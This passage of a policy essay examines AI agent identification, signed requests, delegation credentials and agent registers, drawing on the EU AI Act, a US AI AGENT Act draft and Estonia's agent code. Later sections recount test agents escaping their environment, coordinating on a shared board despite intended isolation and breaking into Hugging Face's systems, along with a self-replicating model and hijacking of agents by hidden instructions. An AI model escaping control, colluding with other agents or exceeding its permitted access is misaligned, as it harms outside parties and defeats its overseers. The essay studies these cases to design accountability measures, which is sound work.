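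Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose such a scheme in *IDs for AI Systems*. Each ID has a set of attributes and a unique identifier for an instance, which they treat as roughly one chat session. The identifier combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft but also leads to records about others of the same type. The attributes they tentatively suggest include a document describing the system and its tests, a database of past incidents, and links to the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

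Existing identifiers are limited. An agent's access token for an online service usually identifies a user or device only to that service, and anyone can copy a system's name into a request. Chan and colleagues want a recipient to be able to check that nobody altered the ID in transit, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Encrypted connections, digital signatures and existing techniques for binding credentials to content could meet these conditions. The recipient must also have reason to trust the issuer, but Chan and colleagues leave that problem aside.

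Chan and colleagues assign the job of issuing IDs to deployers, meaning organisations that run AI systems for users. Deployers can't detect every new instance. A user might combine two rented instances in their own program, or copy an old conversation into a new session so that the two aren't linked. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, and think IDs are most useful where agents make large payments or, like the gym's agent, contact people.

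### Signed requests and delegation credentials

Engineers have since drafted some of the necessary parts. In May 2025, Meunier (2025) announced two drafts for identifying automated web traffic. They build on an existing standard for signing web messages and add a way to find the sender's keys. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the current text, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). It replaced Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, a draft with no formal standing in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

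Suppose Company B's agent, working for the gym chain, asks an email service to send a payment reminder. A signed request would work roughly as follows.

1. **Issue of a key.** B creates a matching pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one in a directory on its own website. The IETF text specifies the format of this directory and a standard address for it.
2. **Signature.** The agent's software uses the private key to calculate a signature over chosen parts of the request, such as its destination and the time. It sends the signature with the request, along with a header that points to B's directory.
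3. **Check by the recipient.** The email service fetches the public key and tests the signature. If it matches, somebody with B's private key signed those parts of the request, and nobody has changed them since.
4. **Log entry.** The service stores the request, the signature, the time and the public key. B records which instance made the request and for which customer. A mandate would have to require both records, because the check works just as well if nobody keeps them.
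5. **Revocation.** If a thief obtains the private key, B removes the public key from its directory. A service that has saved a copy may go on accepting the stolen key until it looks again. Investigators also need to know when B revoked the key, so that they can tell B's earlier requests from the thief's later ones.

The signature identifies B, not the gym chain. If B uses one key for all its customers, the email service cannot tell them apart. A delegation credential adds a signed record of who gave the agent permission, for what and until when. OAuth, a widely used standard, already uses tokens to let people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. Arbel and colleagues would use similar tokens inside an A-corp. One token might let a sub-agent inspect network settings but not change them, while another might let a different sub-agent spend up to $100. The holder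 of the main key could revoke either token without affecting the other.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to apply such standards to agents. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes linking users to the agents that act for them and logging each action against the agent's identity. It also asks basic questions, including whether an agent's identity should last longer than one task and how to bind its actions to a human's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 responses, but in November *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still listed the demonstration project as planned. NIST staff have continued the discussion in blog posts, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent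 Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

NIST's project will begin with agents inside organisations, where one employer can control both the agent and the systems it uses. It will initially leave out external agents from untrusted sources, the agents a regulator would have most trouble identifying. Private schemes have a similar limit. Hadfield argues that they can manage relations among their members and between the parties to a transaction, but that outsiders need public identification, which an official register could supply. The former gym member, who never agreed to deal with B's agent, would be one of those outsiders.

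### Tracing a complaint through two sub-agents

Suppose the gym chain, Company C, gives B's main agent a credential, signed with the key to C's account, that lets it collect unpaid fees until 31 December. The main agent divides the work between two sub-agents, signing one credential that lets sub-agent 1 read membership records and another that lets sub-agent 2 send messages. Sub-agent 2 sends the false threat through the email service, and the former member complains to a regulator.

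The regulator asks the email service for its log entry, which contains sub-agent 2's signature and credential. The main agent signed that credential, and C's account signed the main agent's own credential. B's customer records show that the account belongs to C and which manager opened it, so the regulator can trace the message to C. It can probably rule out sub-agent 1 as the sender, because that agent had no permission to send anything. To decide whether B or C was at fault, it still needs B's instructions and C's orders.

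Now suppose that sub-agent 2 runs on the servers of another company, D, and that the main agent sends it the task in an ordinary, unsigned message. Sub-agent 2 signs its request with D's key, so the email service accepts it and the regulator can trace the threat as far as D. D's records include a message that appears to come from C's agent, but anybody could have written it, so C can deny having sent it. The credentials that C and the main agent signed are still valid, but nothing connects them to the email.

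The regulator may still find C through payment records or internet addresses. Chan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a user's agent creates sub-agents with several deployers to make scam calls. The police follow the linked IDs back to the user, getting a warrant for the deployers' logs if they need one. Chan and colleagues conservatively estimate that IDs would save time in such an investigation but might not let the police do anything they couldn't do otherwise.

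The more times agents pass on a task, the more likely the chain of records is to have a gap. If each link has a 95 per cent chance of leaving a signed record that somebody keeps, and links fail independently, the regulator can complete a four-link trace about 81 per cent of the time and a ten-link trace only about 60 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they are a reason for a mandate to limit how often agents can pass on a task, or to require recipients to check the whole chain before acting.

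### How identification fails

A thief with B's private key can sign requests that look exactly like B's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers may also compromise the authorities that vouch for keys. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from attackers. Credentials that expire quickly also limit the damage from a theft. An attacker who can hide instructions in material the agent reads may not need to steal a key, because the hijacked agent signs the attacker's requests itself. For such reasons, Chan and colleagues think IDs should probably not be conclusive evidence, especially against people who lack the expertise to challenge them.

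Sharing credentials causes a less dramatic problem. If forty employees at C use one credential, investigators can trace an action to the company but not to the manager who ordered it. That may be enough to fine the company, but not to show who knew that the agent was a henchman. People may also lend an ID deliberately. Chan and colleagues expect some reluctance, since a borrower could ruin the ID's reputation, but they compare such lending to adults buying alcohol for minors.

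A valid signature establishes who made a declaration, but the declaration may still be false. The named owner may be a front, or the system may have changed since its last test. Honest mistakes are also likely. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system. They suggest regular audits, and a mandate could add penalties for false entries.

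It can also be unclear who is responsible for an agent's actions even when every signature is valid. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. For example, a junior employee might connect an agent to C's accounts without approval. Blycha and colleagues believe most organisations already have unapproved agents running. They propose tying each AI system to an identified legal person and checking its legal authority whenever it acts, though they list empirical testing of their design among the open questions.

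A legislature could partly close this gap with a default rule. If a trace stops, the last identified person in the chain would be responsible for the act until they produced a signed record of who gave them the task. D would then have a strong reason to reject unsigned tasks. The rule would need an exception for people who promptly report stolen credentials, and it would work badly against somebody who runs an agent on their own computer and never identifies themselves.

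Being able to trace an agent's actions perfectly doesn't show that the agent obeys the law. An agent willing to break the law for its owner can still sign every request correctly, and the owner may not mind giving a name if the offences are hard to detect. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's ID could include a certificate from an independent tester showing that nobody has planted malicious instructions in the agent's history. An ID could also include a certificate that the agent follows the law, but it would be only as reliable as the test used.

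### The privacy objection

Records that help victims find wrongdoers could also help companies and governments track innocent people. Someone using an agent to look for medical or legal help has good reason not to leave the same identifier on every website. Chan and colleagues warn that services could track IDs as they track cookies, and that the times and details of an agent's activity might reveal its user even if the ID contains no name. Services might rank users unfairly, and advertisers or political campaigns might try to influence long-lived personal agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

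The usual reply to privacy concerns is to separate the identifier from the user's name. The recipient sees a code and whatever facts it needs, such as the agent's $100 spending limit. The deployer keeps the user's identity and discloses it only in response to a legal demand. Cryptographic methods can sometimes prove a single fact without revealing the rest of a record. A legislature could also require IDs only for consequential acts and make deployers delete their records after a fixed period, though if the period is short, the records needed to identify the user would be gone before late complaints arrive.

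If deployers disclose users' identities only on legal demand, users' protection depends on the courts that control disclosure. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that hackers could steal a deployer's database of users, and that an overreaching government could force the deployer to open it. Giving an agent a different identifier for each service would prevent much of the tracking across services, but the services could then no longer see that the same malfunctioning agent was causing problems for all of them. The deployer could still connect their reports if it responded to them.

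These objections are strongest for people who use personal agents and much weaker for businesses. A gym chain that sends payment demands has little claim to anonymity. A mandate could therefore require commercial agents to disclose the company behind them to everyone they contact, but require a warrant to reveal the names of private users.

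## Designing a register of agents

When Company B's agent signs a request, the recipient checks the signature against a directory on B's own website, which helps only while B is honest and still in business. A register is an official or recognised list of agents, or of the companies that provide them, and it gives outsiders a record that B does not control. With a register, the regulator enforcing a law-following mandate would know whom to inspect and could withdraw registration from a provider whose agents break the law.

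China already registers algorithms and chatbots, as Hadfield notes, but the United States has no register specifically for AI. Most designs for a register of agents are still bills or academic proposals, and they differ widely even on what the register should list.

### What the register lists

Suppose a provider sells three different agents to 300 businesses, and each business uses one of them and starts 50 instances a day. A register of providers would need one entry, a register of systems three, and a register of deployments 300. A register of instances would gain 15,000 entries a day, mostly for instances that stop running by the evening.

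Provider entries cost little and give a claimant someone to sue, but if one agent fails, the regulator can only remove the provider altogether, including its agents that work properly. With system entries, the regulator can remove a single product and see which version was tested. Deployment entries show who uses an agent and for what, which an investigator needs if the fault lies in a customer's instructions, but they go out of date fastest.

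A register can combine these levels. American makers of medical devices must register both their establishments and the devices they market. Articles 49 and 71 of the EU's AI Act similarly require the provider of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to enter both itself and the system in an EU database before putting it on the market or into service, as Blycha and colleagues explain. A provider that has judged its Annex III system not to be high-risk must register it too, so the authorities can see who is relying on that exemption. The 2024 text of Article 49 also requires public authorities to register their own use of most high-risk Annex III systems.

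These duties take effect in December 2027, along with the other Annex III rules. Blycha and colleagues point out that most agents probably fall outside Annex III, and that the EU scheme does not link a system's database entry to what the system does while running. The database would normally omit B's debt-collection agent.

Blycha and colleagues would go further and register every agent that does anything consequential, along with the data it uses. They want each agent registered when it is created, because an agent registered later has no record of who authorised its earlier acts. For a mandate on commercial agents, it would probably be enough to register providers and systems and make each provider keep a current list of deployments for the regulator.

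### Whether entry is compulsory

Estonia is planning a voluntary register. In June 2026 the government announced that it would give agents personal ID numbers so that people would not have to hand a bot their entire digital identity (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). Some newspapers took this to mean that bots would get legal rights. Ilves (2026) replied in *Built for Delegation* that Estonia was only extending its existing systems for identity and delegated authority to software acting for a user.

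Estonia has since narrowed its plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes a draft under which a person could register an "agent code", stored in a shared register so that authorities can check on whose behalf an agent is acting. The first version also let companies register and allowed several agents per person. The October version limited registration to individuals, with one agent each, until the government has seen how the system works. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November to create the code by amending the Public Information Act. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the aim is to make clear whether a person or their agent performed an act, and to keep agents' acts safe, controlled and linked to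 a specific human.

A voluntary code helps an honest person show that their agent, rather than they themselves, accepted a contract. It does little to enforce a mandate, because anyone who expects trouble can choose not to register their agent. The one-agent limit also excludes businesses like the gym chain and B, which a mandate would mainly concern.

If registration is compulsory, someone has to notice missing entries. Hadfield would spread that work by making businesses that deal with AI check the register, just as employers must check that a new worker is authorised to work and banks must check that a company exists. Her most detailed proposal would penalise businesses that buy access to advanced models without checking, and she suggests the same method for anyone who transacts with an agent. Providers would then register because customers could not safely deal with them otherwise. Blycha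 and colleagues cite a November newspaper report that Singapore is assessing whether it needs a national registry and exploring whether the internet's domain name system could be adapted to track agents.

### Declaration or test

Under the simplest procedure, a provider fills in a form declaring that its agents comply. Hadfield's proposed register of advanced AI models would go slightly further. Developers would have to disclose a model's size, training data, known risks and test results, with penalties for fraud and omissions, but would not have to pass any test. Disclosure alone suits a government still working out what to regulate. A law-following mandate, however, already sets a standard, and a provider's word is poor evidence that an agent meets it. A declaration still has some legal value, since a regulator may find it easier to prove that a specific claim was false than that a design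 was careless.

Testing an agent beforehand gives better evidence but takes longer and may measure the wrong thing. China's 2024 draft security standard for licensing AI models, which Hadfield cites, requires a model to answer a minimum share of questions from a standard bank correctly. A developer could train an agent to pass such a test, and its answers would reveal little about how it would handle a company's bank account.

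A legislature could also let providers register an agent before anyone evaluates it. If the evaluation came 180 days later, then at the earlier rates of 200,000 tasks a day and one unlawful act per 100,000 tasks, a compliant agent would commit about 360 unlawful acts in the meantime, and an agent ten times worse would commit about 3,600. A cap on payments or on the number of instances during the waiting period would limit the damage without delaying the launch.

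### Who can read it

Hadfield proposes giving details about advanced models only to the government, which needs them to understand the technology, so that developers could keep their commercial secrets. An agent's identification, by contrast, would be public so that claimants could find it.

Blycha and colleagues propose a register in which anyone could look up an agent by its identifier, but nobody could enter a person's name and get a list of their agents. The register would hold only the agent's identity and events such as a change of owner, while more detailed records would stay in private systems that only the relevant parties can open. This protects ordinary users well, but if the public entry leaves out the owner's name, the former gym member would have to make a further request before she could sue.

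For businesses, the public entry could list only the provider's name, an address for legal papers, the version of each system and whether the registration is still valid. Test results and customer lists could stay with the regulator.

The AI Act's database is meant to be mostly public, but the 2024 text puts high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a section that only officials can read. There are good reasons not to tell suspects which tools the police use. However, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan most want a mandate in policing, and a closed section leaves officials to check on other officials. Giving a court or parliamentary committee access to that section would partly solve this problem.

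### What entry earns and what removal costs

A regulator's threat to remove a provider from the register works only if registration is valuable to the provider. *Agents, Inc.* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, models registration on company law and, as Blycha and colleagues summarise it, has three tiers of increasing value. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records what the agent does, which deployer is responsible, what data it may use and how autonomous it is, and gives the deployer legal protections in return. Full registration adds a contract for resolving disputes and a surety bond, which guarantees money in advance in case the agent does harm.

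The bond would help victims when the responsible company is insolvent. The legal protections are riskier for a mandate because, if they limit a deployer's liability, someone running an AI henchman would have a strong reason to register it. A legislature should therefore withdraw them for any agent that a regulator proves is not law-following.

Hadfield relies instead on excluding unregistered agents from the market. If other businesses must check an agent's registration before dealing with it, revoking the registration works as an "off-switch" that quickly ends the agent's economic value. Businesses would have to check continually, possibly at every request, because an agent could lose its registration at any time.

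| Scheme | What it lists | Who must register | What an entry earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (June 2026 draft) | Providers of consumer agents | Providers whose agents use large platforms' special interfaces | Access to those platforms |
| EU database | Providers and Annex III systems | Providers of those systems, even if they consider them exempt | Lawful entry to the EU market |
| Werbach | Agents, in three tiers | Deployers have incentives to register | Legal protections |
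| Blycha and colleagues | Agents and the data they use | Anyone whose agent does something consequential | Dealings with others that admit only registered agents |
| Hadfield | Agents | Agents taking part in markets | Dealings with businesses that must check |
| Estonia's agent code | One agent per individual | Nobody | A way to show that an agent is acting for someone |

### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act would turn many of these choices into American law. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, which was referred to the Commerce Committee (US Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced bill includes a registration scheme run by the FTC, removal of noncompliant providers, outside certification and duties that nobody can waive. More specific provisions,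 such as the size thresholds and deadlines, come from the June draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), and the introduced bill may differ on them.

The bill is mainly about competition. It would let people shop, manage accounts or handle social media on large platforms with an agent of their choice instead of the platform's own. The draft defines a large platform as one that had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These platforms would have to maintain an interface that outside agents can use on fair terms. In return, each agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent uses the interface. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office says registration should keep out malicious apps posing as helpful ones, such as the quiz app that Cambridge Analytica used to harvest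 Facebook data.

A registered provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply with duties to the user. An agent must protect the user's data, act with ordinary prudence and keep real-time records of its actions. It must not benefit itself at the user's expense or cause the user foreseeable harm. It may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent then has the same duties. Neither a contract nor the user's consent can waive any of these requirements.

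### One provider from application to removal

Company E is a hypothetical start-up whose agent buys household goods for subscribers on a marketplace with 80 million American customers. The Act is in force, and the FTC has used its power under the draft to let providers register by self-attestation. E submits a form declaring that its agent complies, and the agent starts shopping the next day.

Three weeks later the marketplace finds that E's agent stores customers' passwords carelessly. The draft allows platforms to set reasonable security standards, which they must file with the FTC for publication, and to refuse agents that fail them. The marketplace blocks the agent, sends E its reasons and reports the refusal to the FTC. E has 14 calendar days to fix the problem. The draft puts that figure in brackets, so it is presumably provisional. E can also appeal to the FTC, which may restore access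 if the refusal was arbitrary or the evidence did not support it. The appeal protects E from a marketplace that wants customers to use the marketplace's own agent. In this case E fixes the fault and regains access.

Within 180 days of E's application, the FTC or a recognised certification body must evaluate the registration. A certifier must publish standards at least as strict as the statutory duties and assess agents periodically. No single provider or platform may control it or supply most of its income. If a certifier approves E's agent, the law presumes that E complies until somebody proves otherwise. The draft has no clear rule for what happens if the evaluation is unfavourable or late. The FTC can deregister a provider for violating the duties, but an agent could look unsafe to an evaluator before any violation has occurred.

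In its second year E begins to take commissions from certain sellers, and its agent starts to favour them. Warner's office accepts that providers might earn money from affiliate links as long as the consumer's interests still come first, so the FTC has to show that the agent chose worse products because E was being paid. The agent's records would be the obvious evidence, but the draft lets users tell an agent to delete them. A mandate should require the provider to keep a copy for investigators for a fixed period, even if the user asks for the records to be deleted.

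One bad purchase might be a mistake, but the draft treats a "pattern or practice" of violations by an agent as the provider's own. This applies both to deregistration and to other enforcement, including fines that the FTC would calculate per affected user, so the FTC would not have to prove what E's managers knew. The draft sets no number or rate of violations that amounts to a pattern. Since 50 violations would be 5% of 1,000 purchases but only 0.0005% of 10 million, a regulator would be wise to set a rate in advance. A separate clause seems to allow deregistration whenever a provider's agent has violated the duties and does not mention a pattern, although the summary from Warner's office refers to "repeat violations".

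The FTC deregisters E. Because the draft registers providers, all of E's agents lose their registration, including a travel agent that nobody has complained about. The marketplace may now refuse them, but the draft does not clearly require it to. E's customers need another agent, perhaps in the middle of an order, and the draft gives them no transition period. E can still work with smaller shops, which the scheme does not cover. Its founders could also start a new company and register it, since the draft does not make applicants disclose whether they ran a provider that the FTC has removed. A mandate could close that gap by requiring applicants to name their owners and directors, and by barring for some years those responsible for a serious breach.

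### Adapting the Act to a law-following mandate

Removal would have hurt E because it breached its duties to its users. An agent that breaks the law for its users may not breach those duties. If E's agent lied to sellers to get refunds and never got caught, the users would be better off and the agent would arguably have done its job. The duty to avoid foreseeable harm to the user covers crimes likely to get the user into trouble, but a henchman already avoids those crimes. The draft lets platforms exclude an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity. To cover less obvious lawbreaking, a legislature would have to add a duty to obey a defined set of laws.

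The register would also have to let outsiders complain. The draft provides a complaints procedure for users, large platforms and even agents themselves. A seller cheated by an agent could not use it, nor could the former gym member. The draft leaves it to an interagency working group to develop proposals on harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill also does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

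The scheme's largest gap concerns agents that control a user's browser and enter a platform as though they were the user. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the bill does not deal with them. Such an agent does not need the separate interface for registered agents, so its provider might not need to register. Honest providers would still have some reason to use the interface, because platforms have to keep it open to them, but a henchman's provider would probably prefer the browser. A mandate should therefore base the duty to register on what an agent does, regardless of how it connects.

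### Security and the burden on small operators

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism of the agent code and told ministries not to approve the draft. It considered the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous if adopted as written. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration alone does not secure an agent, which also needs authentication and signatures as strong as those of a national ID card. If people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, the country's overall security could fall. Daily Baltic reports that only the State Chancellery, and no ministry, approved the draft by the deadline.

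Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, replied that the code would not give agents identities, but would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. She added that people already give agents their credit card details. That is a fair argument for regulating agents, but it doesn't answer Ansper, because a code that others trust is worth stealing. A register should therefore not hold passwords or keys that let anyone act as an agent. If it contains only identifiers, public keys and the status of each registration, a thief who copies it learns little. An attacker who could change entries would be more dangerous, since they might mark an accomplice as approved. Blycha and colleagues want a register that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, which would at least help investigators find the change.

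Registration would burden small operators most. The June draft counts anyone who runs an agent for their own use as a provider, so a student whose home-made agent reorders printer ink through a large shop's interface would have to register and take reasonable measures to ensure compliance. Registration could also overload the FTC. If 100,000 hobbyists registered in the same month, the FTC and its certifiers would have to evaluate about 560 of them a day to finish within 180 days. Exempting small operators would solve this, but it would also exempt criminals who operate on a small scale.

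Estonia's approach is better for individuals because it builds on an identity system that people already have. A mandate could let individuals register in a few minutes with that digital identity and rely on the test results for the underlying product. It could require a full evaluation only if they had substantially altered the product. A start-up like E is at a disadvantage because a large competitor can more easily afford the certificate that earns a presumption of compliance. Publicly funded testing for small firms would reduce that disadvantage.

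### Missing technology and a political registrar

It may be impossible at present to check compliance with the Act's duties. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) writes that the Act needs, among other things, reliable records of what an agent did and why, a way for users to cut an agent off, and better security and privacy controls. She argues that a model's written reasoning does not reliably explain its behaviour, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. It may also be hard to tell whether an agent that chose the wrong product was favouring its provider or had misunderstood what its user wanted.

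Goodman does not think this is fatal, provided that institutions are strong enough to push the technology forward. A legislature can also separate the parts of a register that are ready from those that are not. A list of providers with addresses for legal papers needs no new technology. Checking a registration during a transaction needs common standards, which NIST would have 180 days to identify or write under the draft. That deadline looks optimistic because NIST's demonstration project on agent identity was still being planned in November. Certifying that an agent will obey the law when nobody is watching is still a research problem, so such a certificate should give a provider little protection for now.

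Goodman is more worried about the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, and she thinks the registration requirement in particular may assume more independence than the FTC now has. An official who can remove a company from the register can shut its agents out of the largest American platforms, and might be tempted to do so to punish a company that has displeased the government. A law-following mandate would make the temptation stronger, because almost every agent breaks some law occasionally and an official could choose whom to pursue.

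Blycha and colleagues propose that the registrar owe duties of independence to a court or regulator, and suggest that a state could accredit a private registry instead of running its own. A legislature could also require published reasons, a hearing before removal except in emergencies, and a quick appeal to a court. The June draft leaves the procedure for deregistration entirely to the FTC.

### People who will not register

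Criminals will leave their agents off the register or describe them falsely. Blycha and colleagues argue that unregistered agents will still have fewer places to buy computing power or sell their work as more businesses refuse to deal with them. They expect the benefit of registration to grow with the share of agents on the register, so they want registration to start before unregistered agents become common.

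Blycha and colleagues' hardest case is an agent that copies itself. They cite an October 2026 experiment by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four out of five trials, though the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Nobody is responsible for such an agent in any useful sense, and it cannot be switched off from one central place. A register would make it harder for the agent to trade but, as Blycha and colleagues concede, would not stop it from taking over a device.

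The same limit applies to agents with a known owner. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did not request access, so a rule letting platforms refuse unregistered agents would not have kept them out.

Registration makes some cases easier to prove. To show that somebody possesses or deploys a henchman, a regulator needs evidence about the agent's design. If operating an unregistered agent is itself an offence, the regulator only has to show that the agent was running, that the law required it to be registered and that it wasn't. For this to be fair, the duty to register has to be clear and easy to meet, and the penalty for an honest oversight should be small.

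## Finding unregistered agents and cutting off their access

A regulator has to find an agent before it can prove that the agent was running unregistered, and it has to trace the agent to someone before it can penalise them. It also helps to know why the agent isn't registered, because a response that suits a criminal would be unfair to a student.

### Why an agent may be missing from the register

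Some operators don't know they have to register. A student whose home-made agent reorders printer ink has probably never read a statute about AI. A warning and a short form would bring most such people onto the register, and the companies they deal with could deliver the warning. For example, a shop's interface could answer an unsigned request with an error message that explains how to register.

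Other operators know the rule but ignore it because registration costs money or leads to an evaluation they might fail. Most of them are ordinary businesses with a name and a bank account, so a regulator can trace them fairly easily. They also lose a lot if customers and platforms stop dealing with them. Making registration cheaper would lead more of them to register.

Operators who hide are much harder to deal with. They may give false names, pass an agent off as a human customer or steal a registered company's key. A warning won't change their behaviour, and the regulator can't remove them from a register they never joined. It needs investigators who can demand records from other companies. It can also make it harder for these operators to get paid or rent computing power.

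Finally, an organisation may be running agents without knowing it. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) points out that employees may activate agents, vendors may deploy them, and third-party software may contain them. A heavy fine for every unregistered agent would discourage organisations from looking. A mandate could instead give organisations that find and report an agent 30 days to register it or shut it down without penalty. Organisations that never looked would not get this protection.

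From outside, the student's unsigned request may look just like a criminal's. The first response should therefore be to ask for something an honest operator can easily provide, such as a registration number.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Gottheimer and fellow US Representative Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It mainly addresses agents that an organisation doesn't know it has. The bill would direct NIST to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, monitoring it in real time, revoking its access, and verifying who built and operates it without relying only on the vendor's word.

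The bill would give NIST a year after enactment to produce the standards, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Axios article on Congressman Mike Lawler's website. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to follow them. Those companies might then apply the same standards to products they sell elsewhere.

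The bill would mostly produce voluntary inventories that organisations keep of their own networks. Gottheimer therefore overstates it when he says, in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". The law requires drivers to have a licence, and a police officer can look up any driver. The gym chain's inventory would help the gym discover that a manager had connected an unapproved agent to its email, but it would not help the former member who received the threat. A legislature could adopt the bill's standards as part of a mandate, but it would also have to require registration and give outsiders a way to use the records.

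### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Tracing an agent can take days even when its operator is a well-known company willing to help. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know who was behind the agents or what model they used, which could have been a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model.

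The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to a technical report OpenAI published later, the company had not yet connected the intrusion with its own agents. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to unusual activity in an internal test of cybersecurity skills. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files linked to that activity. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the network name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

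OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model used only for internal research. The Decoder notes that OpenAI realised this at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

The evaluation organisation METR later investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents using a shared message board at about 1,200, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on 11 July, nine days before the two companies connected their investigations. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and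 used about $400,000 in computing credits, which gives some idea of what a regulator would need for a case of this size.

Hugging Face first tried to use commercial models in its own investigation, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs it sent contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. A regulator should arrange access to a suitable model before it needs one. Developers of law-following agents should also make sure that agents that refuse to help with crime will still help investigate it.

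### What a register would have changed

A register would probably not have prevented the break-in, since the agents never asked for access. Neither the EU database nor Senator Warner's draft would have covered the internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release.

A register might still have made attribution faster. If developers had been required to list the network names they use for testing, Hugging Face could have looked up the OpenAI server and called a named contact. The time saved would depend on when Hugging Face's investigators noticed the server's name. OpenAI was still running the cybersecurity test on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, so an earlier match could have led OpenAI to stop the test sooner.

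A register would also have given the authorities a list of companies to ask. On 16 July a regulator could have sent every registered developer a confidential description of the stolen credentials and required each one to search its logs within 24 hours. OpenAI found the match soon after it looked in the right place. This method works for developers that keep good records and answer honestly, but an operator in hiding would not reply.

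Victims may also not know they were affected unless the operator tells them. OpenAI found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and promised to notify the services' owners. A mandate should therefore require operators to report promptly to the regulator and everyone affected when an agent leaves its permitted environment, even if the agent is only being tested.

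### Enforcement through other companies

Hadfield suggests making businesses check the register before serving an agent. Because most agents depend on other companies for accounts, payments or computing power, these checks could cut off unregistered agents that no regulator has found.

| Who could refuse | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Blocking of agents that the platform has not approved | A general duty to check a register |
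| Payment firms | Voluntary schemes for recognising approved agents | Refusal of all payments by unregistered agents |
| Cloud providers | Customer accounts, billing records and terms of use | A duty to check that customers' agents are registered |
| Other agents | Signature checks where both sides support them | A general rule against dealing with unverified agents |
| Chips | No general scheme | Hardware that runs only certified agents |

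Payment firms have already begun to identify approved agents. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, a scheme that requires agents to register before they can pay for things on a user's behalf. Visa followed in October 2025 with a protocol that lets shops check an approved agent's signature. But an agent that types its user's card number into an ordinary checkout page looks much like the user. Many illegal acts also involve no payment by the agent. The gym's agent, for example, bought nothing, although some payment firm presumably handled the $900 that the former member sent.

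A cloud provider knows who pays for its computers and can switch them off. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. Such a rule would identify the customer but not the software. A provider cannot reliably tell an agent from other programs without inspecting its customers' work, which hospitals and banks would have good reason to resist. A more realistic rule would require cloud providers to keep customer records and to suspend a deployment when a regulator identifies it. This rule would not affect someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

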